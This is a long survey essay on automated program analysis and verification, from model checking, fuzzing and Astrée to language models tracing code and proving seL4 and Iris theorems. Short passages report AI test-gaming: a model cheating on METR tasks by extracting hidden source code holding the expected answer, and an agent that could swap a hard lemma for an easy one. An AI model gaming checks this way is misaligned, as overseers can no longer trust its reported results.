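In a deductive verifier, a person writes the specification and the invariant, and the tool generates the individual steps and passes them to a solver. *Overflow Checking*, a page in the manual for the Go verifier Gobra, demonstrates the tool on a binary search. Gobra rejects the original line as a possible overflow and accepts the repaired one, because the invariant guarantees that low is never negative and never larger than high. But Gobra checks for overflow only if the user asks it to, and the manual describes the check as experimental. A proof made with the default settings would not rule out the fault that Bentley missed.

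### Checking many runs

Model checking explores the states that a system can reach and looks for bad ones. Take the two modules described earlier, which lock the customer accounts and the transaction log in opposite orders. Each module holds no locks, one lock or both, which gives nine combinations. Three of these are impossible because both modules would hold the same lock. In one of the remaining six, each module holds one lock and waits for the lock that the other holds. A model checker finds this state almost instantly.

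When there are too many states to list, bounded model checking limits the length of the runs it checks. It writes out a loop's body a fixed number of times, turns the result into one large formula, and uses a solver to check whether any run of that length can fail. Rosette's tutorial applies this method to a short recursive routine that finds square roots. A limit of five calls was too low to cover every input, but with a limit of 16, the solver proved the routine correct for all inputs in 68 seconds.

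A binary search needs at most 31 rounds for any list indexed by 32-bit integers, so a check limited to 31 rounds would still cover every such list. But a check limited to lists of up to 100 elements would miss the error in the original line.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to provoke failures. Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and make small changes to it, so they gradually get deeper into the program. Their success depends on which code they can feed inputs to directly. A fuzzer that fed random legal pairs straight to the midpoint line would find the fault almost at once, because about half of them would overflow, but if it fed lists to the whole search, it would practically never build one with the more than a billion elements needed to trigger the fault.

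Fuzzing that finds no bugs also proves very little. In 2017, OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source programs, was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). Even at that rate, trying every legal pair on the repaired line would take centuries, while the solver needed 160 milliseconds.

### Results on real software

Abstract interpretation has had its most impressive results on aircraft software. Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée, an analyser for C programs, in 2001. According to the École's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in 2003 it analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, in an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC. It raised no alarms, and because the analysis is sound, this proved that the program had no division by zero, arithmetic overflow,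 out-of-bounds array access or similar error.

Cousot (2007) put the corresponding software for the larger A380 at a million lines. IEEE CSS (2019) reports that Astrée analysed the A380's control code in 14 hours with no false alarms, whereas the proof of seL4 took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines. But the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does, while Astrée's result rules out errors such as overflow without showing that the program flies the aircraft safely.

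Eliminating false alarms also took work. The École Normale Supérieure estimates that general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations, and someone would have to investigate each one. Astrée's designers avoided this by building in knowledge of how flight-control programs work, such as the mathematics of the filters that smooth sensor readings. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, reports that the tool still starts with a small number of false alarms, which people have to bring down to zero by tuning it.

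Results were weaker when the researchers moved to avionics software in which several processes run at the same time. According to ANR, the French research funding agency, a version of Astrée for such software could analyse a 1.6-million-line Airbus program after four years of work, "albeit with many alarms".

Amazon's cloud business uses SMT solvers to check settings more than to check programs. Its customers write rules about who may read or change their data, and a long list of permissions and exceptions can easily let in someone they never thought of. A tool called Zelkova translates the rules into a formula. It can then check, for instance, whether the rules allow any request from outside the company. One solver, cvc5, handles about a billion calls a day, according to Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*.

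No group of people could do this by hand, but most of the individual questions are small. Whalen says in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* that Amazon also gives solvers large questions about code and hardware, which are at the limit of what solvers can feasibly answer. Amazon Science's 2026 retrospective, *A decade of mathematical certainty*, reports that Amazon proved a new version of its entire authorisation engine correct and put it into service, where it decides a billion requests a second. Even with a proof, Amazon's engineers also tested the new version against quadrillions of real decisions.

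The company uses model checking for software whose behaviour depends on timing. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* describes how automated tools check the behaviour of ShardStore, part of the company's storage service, in hundreds of millions of scenarios before any change to it reaches customers. These are still only a sample of the possible scenarios, and the method's developers call it lightweight.

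Fuzzing has found the most faults. In its first five months, Google's OSS-Fuzz found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. By May 2025, according to its project page, it had helped people find and fix over 50,000 bugs and 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts its rate of false alarms near zero, which makes sense because a fuzzer reports a failure only after making the program fail.

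But OSS-Fuzz misses whatever its inputs don't reach. The Hacker News (2024) reported a fault in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. Google believed the fault had been there for two decades and that none of the fuzzing set-ups people had written for OpenSSL could have found it. Google also warned that running a line during a test does not show that it is free of bugs. The midpoint line is an example, since every binary search runs it.

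Machines could therefore do a lot of the analysis before language models arrived. They did it best when the property was standard, like the absence of overflow, or when experts had tailored the tool to one kind of program. People still wrote the specifications for other properties, supplied many of the invariants, and judged which alarms were real.

### What no analyser can decide

No tool can solve some of the problems that these tools leave unsolved. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Deciding a property means giving the correct yes or no answer for every program in a finite time. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The proof covers only properties that depend solely on a program's results, such as "never returns a negative number", so it doesn't apply to "has fewer than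 100 lines".

The proof builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in 1936. Suppose someone had written a program HALTS that takes any program p and any input x, and always determines correctly whether p eventually stops on x. Then it would be easy to write another program, CONTRARY, that takes a program p and uses HALTS to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. If p would stop, CONTRARY loops forever, and if p would not stop, CONTRARY stops.

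Suppose we run CONTRARY on its own text. It stops only if HALTS predicted that it would run forever, and it runs forever only if HALTS predicted that it would stop. HALTS is wrong in both cases, so no program like HALTS can exist.

Rice's theorem follows by disguising the halting problem as a question about some other property. Take the property "never returns a negative number", and suppose that a program CHECK could decide it. To find out whether p stops on x, write a new midpoint routine that does two things:

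1. It runs p on x and ignores the result.
2. It then returns (low + high) / 2 in 32-bit arithmetic.

If p stops on x, the routine reaches the second step and returns a negative number for some inputs, but if p never stops, the routine never returns anything. CHECK's answer about the routine would therefore show whether p stops on x. Since no program can determine that for every p and x, CHECK cannot exist. The same construction works for any other non-trivial property, using a program that differs from an endless loop in whether it has that property.

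The proof holds however HALTS works. HALTS could contain a solver, a language model or a superhuman mind, as long as a computer can run it. The theorem also applies to people if a computer could in principle simulate their reasoning. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that it couldn't, because mathematicians can see truths that no program can establish. Most logicians reject their argument because it assumes that human reasoning is consistent and that people can know this.

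People show no sign of being able to solve the halting problem. A programmer can write a few lines that check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. This program stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have worked on that conjecture for more than 250 years without settling it.

### Questions that are finite but too large

Turing's argument assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a fixed amount, so it has a finite number of states. If a program returns to an earlier state without any new input, it will repeat itself forever. In principle, an analyser could therefore decide whether any program on a real machine stops by running it until it either stops or repeats a state. In practice, this could take far too long, because even one kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and so 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶,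 possible states, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Researchers call this growth state explosion, and it starts with very small programs. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations, and three hundred have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. According to the École Normale Supérieure, flight-control programs have thousands of such variables. Running processes at the same time adds more possibilities. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave their steps in 184,756 ways, and three can do so in about 5.6 trillion. Even the binary search has over four billion different paths through its 31 possible rounds.

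Abstract interpretation and solvers are meant to avoid checking such cases one by one, and they often succeed, but there are good reasons to think that no method always can. Deciding whether any input makes a program without loops fail is NP-complete. This means that a method that always answered the question quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems, in scheduling and circuit design for example, for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though this is unproved. Limits have been proved for some other bounded questions. For example, no method can always tell whether a program will stop within a given number of steps in much less time than it takes to run those steps.

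Cryptography shows how this affects ordinary code. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit number. Suppose a program deletes its files if the SHA-256 value of a password equals a constant that the programmer computed from a long secret phrase. To find the input that triggers the deletion, an analyst would have to reverse SHA-256, which no person or machine is known to be able to do. However, almost any reviewer would notice a line that deletes files after such a strange test, and could remove it without learning the phrase.

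### Why the limits leave the comparison open

The theorems are about the hardest cases, which programmers rarely write on purpose. Programmers normally have a reason to believe that a loop will end, and it is often simple. In binary search, for example, the range left to search shrinks at every step. An analyser can look for reasons of this kind. *Proving Termination of Programs with Bitvector Arithmetic* presents a method that uses symbolic execution to collect a program's possible runs and then searches for a quantity that must keep falling until the program stops. This doesn't contradict Turing's result, because the method may finish without an answer.

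Rice's theorem rules out an analyser that always ends with a correct yes or no. It allows one that is never wrong but sometimes answers "unnown" or raises an alarm that someone has to investigate. Astrée's designers cite this limit as their reason for accepting false alarms. The practical measure of an analyser is therefore how often it can give a definite answer about the programs people care about, and how much time and effort that takes.

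People can also write code in a form that analysers can handle. Astrée accepts only C programs whose functions don't call themselves and that don't request extra memory while they run. Avionics programmers can work within these limits, but browser developers could not. Amazon's access rules contain no loops, so a machine can in principle answer any question about them. Amazon Science adds that teams required to write exact specifications often found simpler designs. This is a company's account of its own work, but it fits the earlier evidence that people understand well-structured programs more easily.

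The limits matter most when someone writes a program to be hard to understand. Malware writers scramble their code and can build hard problems from cryptography into it. A faster or more patient analyst may then gain very little, unless rejecting any code it can't understand is enough.

Rice's theorem also rules out a best analyser. Any sound analyser that always finishes must fail to confirm some correct program, since otherwise it would decide the property. Adding that program to the list it accepts produces a slightly better analyser, which must still miss another. No analyst, human or AI, can decide every case, but the theorem does not limit how much better one analyst can be than another.

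## Have language models escaped the human limits?

Yudkowsky warned that an AI running on exact hardware need not be exact itself, and language models have proved him right. The computer does its arithmetic almost perfectly, but it is calculating which piece of text is likely to come next, and likely text can be wrong. If a programmer asks what value a variable will have, a model may return a plausible but wrong number. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether such systems have the human limits.

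### Holding a program in view

Language models can take far more text into account at once than people can. The limit for a model is its context window, which developers measure in tokens (short words or pieces of words). DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 model, cited in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), has "million-token context" in its title. At a rough guess of ten tokens per line, that is 100,000 lines of code. A window that size could hold the seL4 kernel about eleven times over, but the A380's million lines of flight-control software would need ten such windows.

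A model also uses this text differently from how a person uses working memory. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) explains that the text stays available and the model retrieves information from it through a mechanism called attention. Attention gives every earlier position a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what the positions contain. If a model reads six functions in a row, a condition from the second is still available when it reaches the sixth.

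Averaging can dilute relevant information in a long input, though. The weight of a position is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all positions. Suppose one relevant position scores 10 and all the others score 0. The relevant position gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 positions, but only 18% among 100,000. Real models run many attention calculations in parallel and can learn to produce more extreme scores, so this is only one way that length might do harm.

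Experiments confirm that longer inputs can make language models less accurate, even when the models find the relevant passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes a case in which a model could still retrieve the information reliably, but its accuracy on the problem fell by 24.2% when the input was longer.

Reasoning can also interfere with retrieval. *RecaLLM* (2026) tested models on looking up an item directly and on first solving a mathematics problem whose answer determined which item to look up. The models solved the mathematics about equally well at every length, but then retrieved the item much less accurately than when asked for it directly. Even when the researchers supplied the right key and the first part of the entry, the models often made up the rest. A model analysing code could similarly work out which constant matters and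 then copy it wrongly from a file in its context.

### Memory tests borrowed from psychology

In the N-back test, people see a series of letters and decide whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. An early study by Gong and others concluded that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, had a working-memory limit of about three, much like a person. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) challenged that conclusion. Weak models made errors consistent with comparing letters at some other distance, and GPT-3.5 tended to start with the correct task and then drift to a different one as its errors accumulated.

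Gong's 2026 study ruled out this explanation for most of its results. He tested 15 models and found that their median sensitivity, a measure on which guessing scores 0, fell from 2.57 on 1-back to 0.52 on 6-back. Most errors came from lures, letters that matched an earlier one at a nearby but wrong distance. On 2-back, the models accepted 79% of lures that were one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches. People in Oberauer's word-list experiments made similar mistakes.

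Unexpectedly, the models' attention was on the correct letter in most of the matches they missed. A simple classifier that read a model's internal activity could also tell lures from true matches almost perfectly, even in most cases where the model gave the wrong answer. The models erred because they failed to use information they already contained. Sharpening the attention hardly helped, but when Gong instead weakened the internal traces of the competing letters, sensitivity rose in 42 of 43 cases.

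The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and all of them answered without working anything out in writing, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current systems. *Unable to Forget* (2025) provides some evidence from larger models. It covers models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters, and reports that retrieval became steadily less accurate as earlier, similar items accumulated, with no sign of levelling off. Tracking the current value of a variable that a program reassigns fifty times is much the same problem.

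### Predicting what code will do

CRUXEval, a test from 2024, is the standard measure of whether a model can follow code. For each of 800 Python functions, 3 to 13 lines long, the model must give the exact output for a given input without running anything. Smaller open models still get between a third and two thirds of these questions right, but the best commercial models reached about 99% by early 2026, so functions this short are no longer much of a test for them.

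Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. They built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to difficult competition problems. Each program came with one input that produced a short run and another that produced a longer one. In one case, the short run went through a loop five times and the long run 1,002 times. The models also had to give the values of several variables partway through the loop on the long run and just after it. They could not use tools. The table shows the percentage of completed answers that were correct.

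| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

In the first four rows, the models could reason in writing before they answered, which helps them in roughly the way pencil and paper help a person trace a program. Taking away most of this written reasoning cut the overall score of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in mid-2026, from 74.8% to 25.2%.

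Longer inputs can also produce larger numbers and send the program down different branches, so the drop on long runs is not purely an effect of length. The questions about variables add further difficulty, because one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. But on the one piece of library code in the test, a routine for routing flows through a network, the best setting answered only 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other six settings answered none. An ordinary Python interpreter gets all of these questions right.

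### Changing the names and the inputs

A model might do well on familiar code by recognising it, as an experienced programmer does. One way to test this is to change the code without changing what it does. A function called `sort_prices` works the same if renamed `banana`. *When Names Disappear* (2025) uses this kind of renaming to distinguish following what a program does from guessing its purpose.

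Some earlier results were poor. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) tested four small models on CRUXEval. Renaming variables slightly improved their scores, but writing out each repetition of a loop cut them sharply, from 26.5% to 6.6% for Llama 3.2.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, then tried similar changes on much stronger models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 99% on the original functions, 98% after the researchers renamed the variables and 96% after they rewrote the code. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to about 76% in both cases. When the researchers changed the inputs instead of the code, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, while GPT-5.2 fell to 80% and got every input right for only 56% of the programs. If its errors had been scattered at random, that share would have been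 about 10%, so it was mostly failing repeatedly on particular programs.

The score of the smaller and cheaper GPT-5 Nano hardly fell when the inputs changed. Spiess and colleagues suspect that compressing the model made it less prone to memorise. The result could also reflect their use of each model's default settings, which can differ in how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Either way, GPT-5.2's 99% score overstated how well it followed code, and the results for Gemini 3 Pro show that not all language models have this weakness.

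Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.2 all did worse on inputs that make a program fail. Gemini 3 Pro named the right error in 49% of these cases, GPT-5 Nano in 72% and GPT-5.2 in only 15%. The prompt asked for an output, so the models may have made up a believable one when there was none. This is a concern for anyone using a model to look for faults.

### People and models on the same code

Few researchers have given people and models the same code to trace. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. The models and students had to predict the output of 20 functions of fewer than 15 lines, first in plain form and then in versions that software had rewritten to be hard to read.

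The students got 40% right on the plain versions and 31% on the hardest ones. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, got 64% and 56%, but five of the seven models got under 16% on the plain versions. Misleading names lowered the best model's score to 52%, whereas the most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the originals. These students were still undergraduates, and their scores varied so much between versions that the improvement may be due to chance.

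*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) compared physical signs of confusion in people reading code with how improbable a language model rated each part of the same code. The two tended to rise in the same places. This suggests that models and people find similar parts of code strange, which would be useful for marking confusing passages but doesn't fit the idea that models have a wholly new sense for code.

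No published study seems to have given professional programmers and the strongest current models the same tracing tasks, so the nearest evidence is indirect. In the brain-scanning study by Ivanova and colleagues, proficient Python users got about 15% of very simple problems wrong, while the best models get about 1% of CRUXEval's short functions wrong. The problems differ, but it would be surprising if people did better than these models at short traces. On long traces, people would probably give up well before the thousandth iteration of a loop.

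### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the result. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail nearly two in three 100-step tasks, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For an even chance of success, that gives 69 steps when *p* is 0.99 and 693 when *p* is 0.999. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task ten times as long, though the improvement on any single step is hard to notice.

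To test this, they gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was still correct less than half the time after 15 steps.

The accuracy of each step also fell as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more new mistakes. This happened with larger models too, but not with models trained to reason in writing before answering, apparently because they worked out each new step without referring back to their earlier answers.

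The researchers then gave leading reasoning models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps, or about a hundred in a million. That is far better than a person would do unaided, but a few lines of ordinary code would do the same work perfectly.

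More realistic tasks complicate the formula. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 52.1% on very long ones, although the best three still scored about 80% or higher on the very long ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from an error. Part of that fall may occur because failures make runs longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so long runs will include many that were already going badly.

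*LEAD* (2026) found that errors were also concentrated on a few hard steps, and that having a model do each step in isolation helped more than just shortening the text it had to read. A model might therefore handle thousands of routine lines of code correctly but fail repeatedly at one awkward interaction.

### Half the time and four times in five

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes skilled people. It records how often a model succeeds at each task, then fits a curve to find the task lengths at which the model would succeed 50% and 80% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, these lengths were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes respectively, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

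The first figure is almost eleven times the second. If every step carried the same risk of failure, it would be about three times as large, since ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) is 3.1. This check is rough because it uses human working time in place of a count of steps, but it agrees with the finding that some steps are much harder than others. A model may fail at a short task that contains a hard step and complete a much longer task that doesn't.

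The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, so METR could not establish how much further the model would get. The gap between its 50% and 80% horizons is therefore also uncertain. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated. METR considered none of these values reliable.

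Critics also question how well the tasks represent real work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks have to be ones a computer can score, and that mistakes in few of them have the consequences they would in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's data that the 80% horizon on the company's real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. METR's horizons still show that models can now finish well-defined programming jobs that take a person a working day or more. They don't show that a model is as dependable as a person on those jobs, because the horizon is based on how long people take, not how often they succeed.

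### Running the program instead

An agent that can run a program doesn't need to trace it by hand. A computer would finish the 1,002-iteration loop in Chen and colleagues' test in a tiny fraction of a second, and one added line would print the variables at any point. A model avoids most of the tracing errors described above if it runs the program this way.

Meta's Code World Model shows that training can make a model much better at tracing programs without making it better at fixing bugs. It was trained on records of what variables contain as Python programs run, which is probably the closest anyone has come to Yudkowsky's idea of building a sense for code from many sample runs. According to *CWM* (2025), the model scored 87.3% on CRUXEval after supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) when it wrote out the whole run line by line. Chen and colleagues point to a smaller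 version in which training on these records raised the CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. Yet that version's score on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs for agents to fix, barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%.

Checks also make errors compound less, because the formula assumes that nobody catches a mistake. Suppose a test catches nine out of ten wrong steps and the agent redoes each caught step until it passes. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that reliable execution increasingly depends on the software around the model, which organises its work and helps it recover from errors, although researchers find it hard to separate the software's contribution from the model's.

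However, a run only shows what happens on one input. An agent testing Bloch's binary search would still have to suspect that large numbers cause a problem and choose an input that tests them. Sinha and colleagues note that even calling the right tools takes reliable execution. An agent can also use its tools to pass a check without doing the work. In one test that METR (2026) reported, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

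People can use these tools too. Programmers have relied for decades on programs such as debuggers, which show the values of variables, to make up for their poor memories. An agent can read the output much faster and keep setting up new runs long after a person would have stopped, so its advantage is greatest when a fault can be found by trying many things and checking each result.

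## How do AI systems find proofs about software, and how often do they succeed?

Proving theorems about software suits this kind of trial and error unusually well, because a proof checker either accepts or rejects each attempt, and a rejected attempt wastes only time and computing power. Finding the argument was also the slow part for the human experts described earlier, so a system that searches well could take over much of their work.

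### Proof states and tactics

A person using a proof assistant builds a proof from commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the proof state, which is the list of goals still to prove and the facts available for proving them. The proof is complete when no goals remain. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) gives the example of a tiny theorem that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true (P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P). It takes four tactics to prove in Rocq.

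| Tactic | Facts available afterwards | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
| `intros [HP HQ]` | HP: P is true; HQ: Q is true | Q ∧ P |
| `split` | the same | Q, then P |
| `exact HQ` | the same | P |
| `exact HP` | the same | none |

If someone writes `exact HP` while the goal is still Q, Rocq rejects the step, because HP only establishes P.

Theorems about programs usually have the form "if this holds before the operation runs, that holds afterwards". *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the seL4 microkernel. Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, which are tokens that permit them to use particular resources. The theorem is that if the kernel has no dangling pointers (addresses where the expected object no longer exists), it still has none after two valid capabilities are swapped.

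The experts' proof has three lines. The first replaces the swap with its definition, a series of smaller operations. The second works backwards through those operations and calculates what must be true before each one, using a lemma about storing a single capability. (A lemma is a theorem that people prove mainly for use in other proofs.) The third marks the end of the proof.

He and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 to write this proof directly. Both models recognised the setting and chose some of the right tactics, but they misused the one that works backwards and cited lemmas that don't exist. Several rounds of error messages did not help.

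### Searching one step at a time

He and colleagues therefore built a system that asks for one step at a time. They trained small models on 181,887 pairs, each consisting of a proof state from seL4 and the tactic that the experts used next. The system keeps a tree of proof states, beginning with the theorem itself, and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks the most promising unexplored states, at most five in each round.
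2. For each of these, the model proposes 128 possible next tactics.
3. Isabelle tries every proposal and rejects those that are invalid.
4. Simple rules try to repair the rejects. If a tactic doesn't fit the goal, the system tries the same lemmas with other common tactics. If a lemma doesn't exist, the system substitutes real ones with similar names.
5. Other tools look for duplicate states and for counterexamples, which are values that make a goal false. The system discards any state that has either.
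6. The system scores the remaining states and adds them to the tree.

To score a state, the system adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the steps leading to it, then divides by the number of steps. Suppose one path has two steps with probability 0.3 each and another has five steps with probability 0.6 each. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.09 for the short path and about 0.08 for the long one, so a search that used the plain product would go back to the short path. Dividing by length favours the long path because each of its steps has a higher probability.

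The search succeeds when a state has no goals left. If the search runs out of attempts, the system passes the 16 best states to Sledgehammer, an older Isabelle tool that translates goals for SMT solvers and similar programs. Sledgehammer can often finish a proof that it could not have completed alone, because the earlier steps have simplified the goal.

One seL4 theorem gives a bitwise test for whether adding two signed machine numbers overflows, the same fault that broke Bloch's binary search. The model proposed 8,445 steps while proving it. About 44% led to duplicate states, and counterexamples ruled out about 52% of the rest, leaving roughly 2,250 to pursue. This filtering saves a lot of work, but He and colleagues found that looking for counterexamples did not directly raise the overall success rate.

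### Writing the whole proof and repairing it

Kan and colleagues took almost the opposite approach with a system called Aria. They give a complete lemma to Claude Code, a general programming agent that runs here on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent reads the source files, looks up the definitions it needs and writes a whole proof. Rocq then runs the proof step by step. If a step fails, the agent receives the line number, the error message and the goal open at that point. It can then change any part of the proof, including steps that Rocq had accepted, and retry up to 30 times. It keeps a record of its earlier failures while it works on a lemma.

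In this design, the agent decides for itself which lemma to use and how to divide up a goal. The surrounding software mostly prevents cheating and wasted time. It blocks commands that make Rocq accept an unfinished proof, and it stops any tactic that runs for more than five minutes.

It also checks that the original lemma is still there and unchanged. Rocq's kernel cannot do this, because it checks only whether a proof fits the statement in the file. An agent that can edit the file could replace a hard statement with an easy one and prove that instead.

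### What checking does to the odds

Checking each step makes errors compound less, as in the earlier example of an agent that tests its work, and with a proof checker the gain can be far larger. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, an unchecked 100-step proof is right with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If a checker tests each step and the model can make three independent attempts at it, all three fail with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.999, and the whole proof with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

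When the checker tests each step, the model needs only about 1.11 attempts per step on average. If the checker tested only the finished proof, it would still reject every wrong one, but the model would have to write about 38,000 complete proofs for each correct one.

The calculation assumes that a checker tests every step, that attempts are independent, and that an accepted step never leads to a dead end. The first assumption is realistic in a proof assistant, but the other two often fail.

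When an AI system fails to prove a theorem, its further attempts at that theorem tend to fail too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, let their model try each seL4 theorem many times. It proved 37% of the theorems within 5 attempts, 46% within 64 and 52% within 256. If every attempt at every theorem had the same independent chance of success, the result at 5 attempts would put that chance at about 9%, and the model would have proved over 99% of the theorems within 64 attempts. Its chance of success instead varied between theorems, from those it proved easily to those that were practically out of reach however often it tried.

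Dead ends occur because a proof assistant checks whether a step is valid, not whether it helps. For example, one valid way to prove "A or B" is to prove A, but if only B is true, the new goal is impossible. About 96% of the failed searches by He and colleagues on their two test sets went more than ten steps deep. A tree search can return to an earlier state and an agent can rewrite its proof, but both have to detect that the current path is a dead end.

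### Results on seL4

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoReal-Prover, a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small enough for a company to run on its own machines. They trained it on seL4 proofs with a written explanation of each step, and it writes a whole proof at once without consulting Isabelle along the way. It proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%) with up to 256 attempts at each. The theorems came from theories that seL4's developers list as important, and Zhang and colleagues kept them out of the training data.

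The best earlier result that Zhang and colleagues cite is 27.06%, which a study called Selene obtained with GPT-4 on 340 other seL4 theorems. They accept that the different selection of theorems makes direct comparison difficult. Their own success rate ranged from 72% on one part of the project to 28% on the theorems that connect the kernel's design to its C code.

He and colleagues report that their search, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, proved 77.6% of a larger set of seL4 theorems. The paper also reports 692 unsolved theorems, which would put the rate nearer 76%. Either figure is far above the 40.3% of the same theorems that Sledgehammer proved alone, and Sledgehammer is a fairer comparison than GPT-4.

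Both the training and the older proof tools contributed a great deal, and language models at this stage supplemented those tools more than they replaced them. The Mistral model, using the tree search without Sledgehammer, proved nothing before its training on seL4 and about 60% of theorems afterwards. On a sample of 200 theorems, a large general model from DeepSeek proved 5.5% alone. Adding the tree search, a way of finding similar steps and lemmas, and Sledgehammer raised this to 52%. The specially trained small model reached 70% on the same sample with search and Sledgehammer.

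These percentages also count a one-line proof the same as a fifty-line one. The system built by He and colleagues proved about 20% of the theorems whose original proofs were longer than ten lines. All the theorems it proved accounted for just 36.2% of the lines in the experts' proofs. They report that the system would reduce experts' proof-writing effort by 79.8% on average, but this average also gives every theorem the same weight.

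In the experiment behind that figure, He and colleagues gave the system the first part of each expert proof and asked it to finish the proof. Giving it half the lines raised the completion rate only from 77.6% to 79.2%, and giving it nine tenths raised the rate to 86%. When the system could not prove a theorem on its own, a good start from an expert rarely helped. This fits the evidence from other long tasks that a few hard steps cause much of the failure.

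### Results on Iris and reglang

The Aria study, from July 2026, reports no failures. Its main test was Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once and share memory. Such programs are difficult to reason about because a proof has to cover every order in which their operations could occur. Researchers have used Iris to verify parts of file systems, distributed systems and the programming language Rust.

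Kan and colleagues removed the proof of every lemma in the four core modules of Iris and had Aria write new ones. They then did the same for lemmas about Rust's standard libraries and lemmas in reglang, a Rocq library about regular languages (simple patterns of text).

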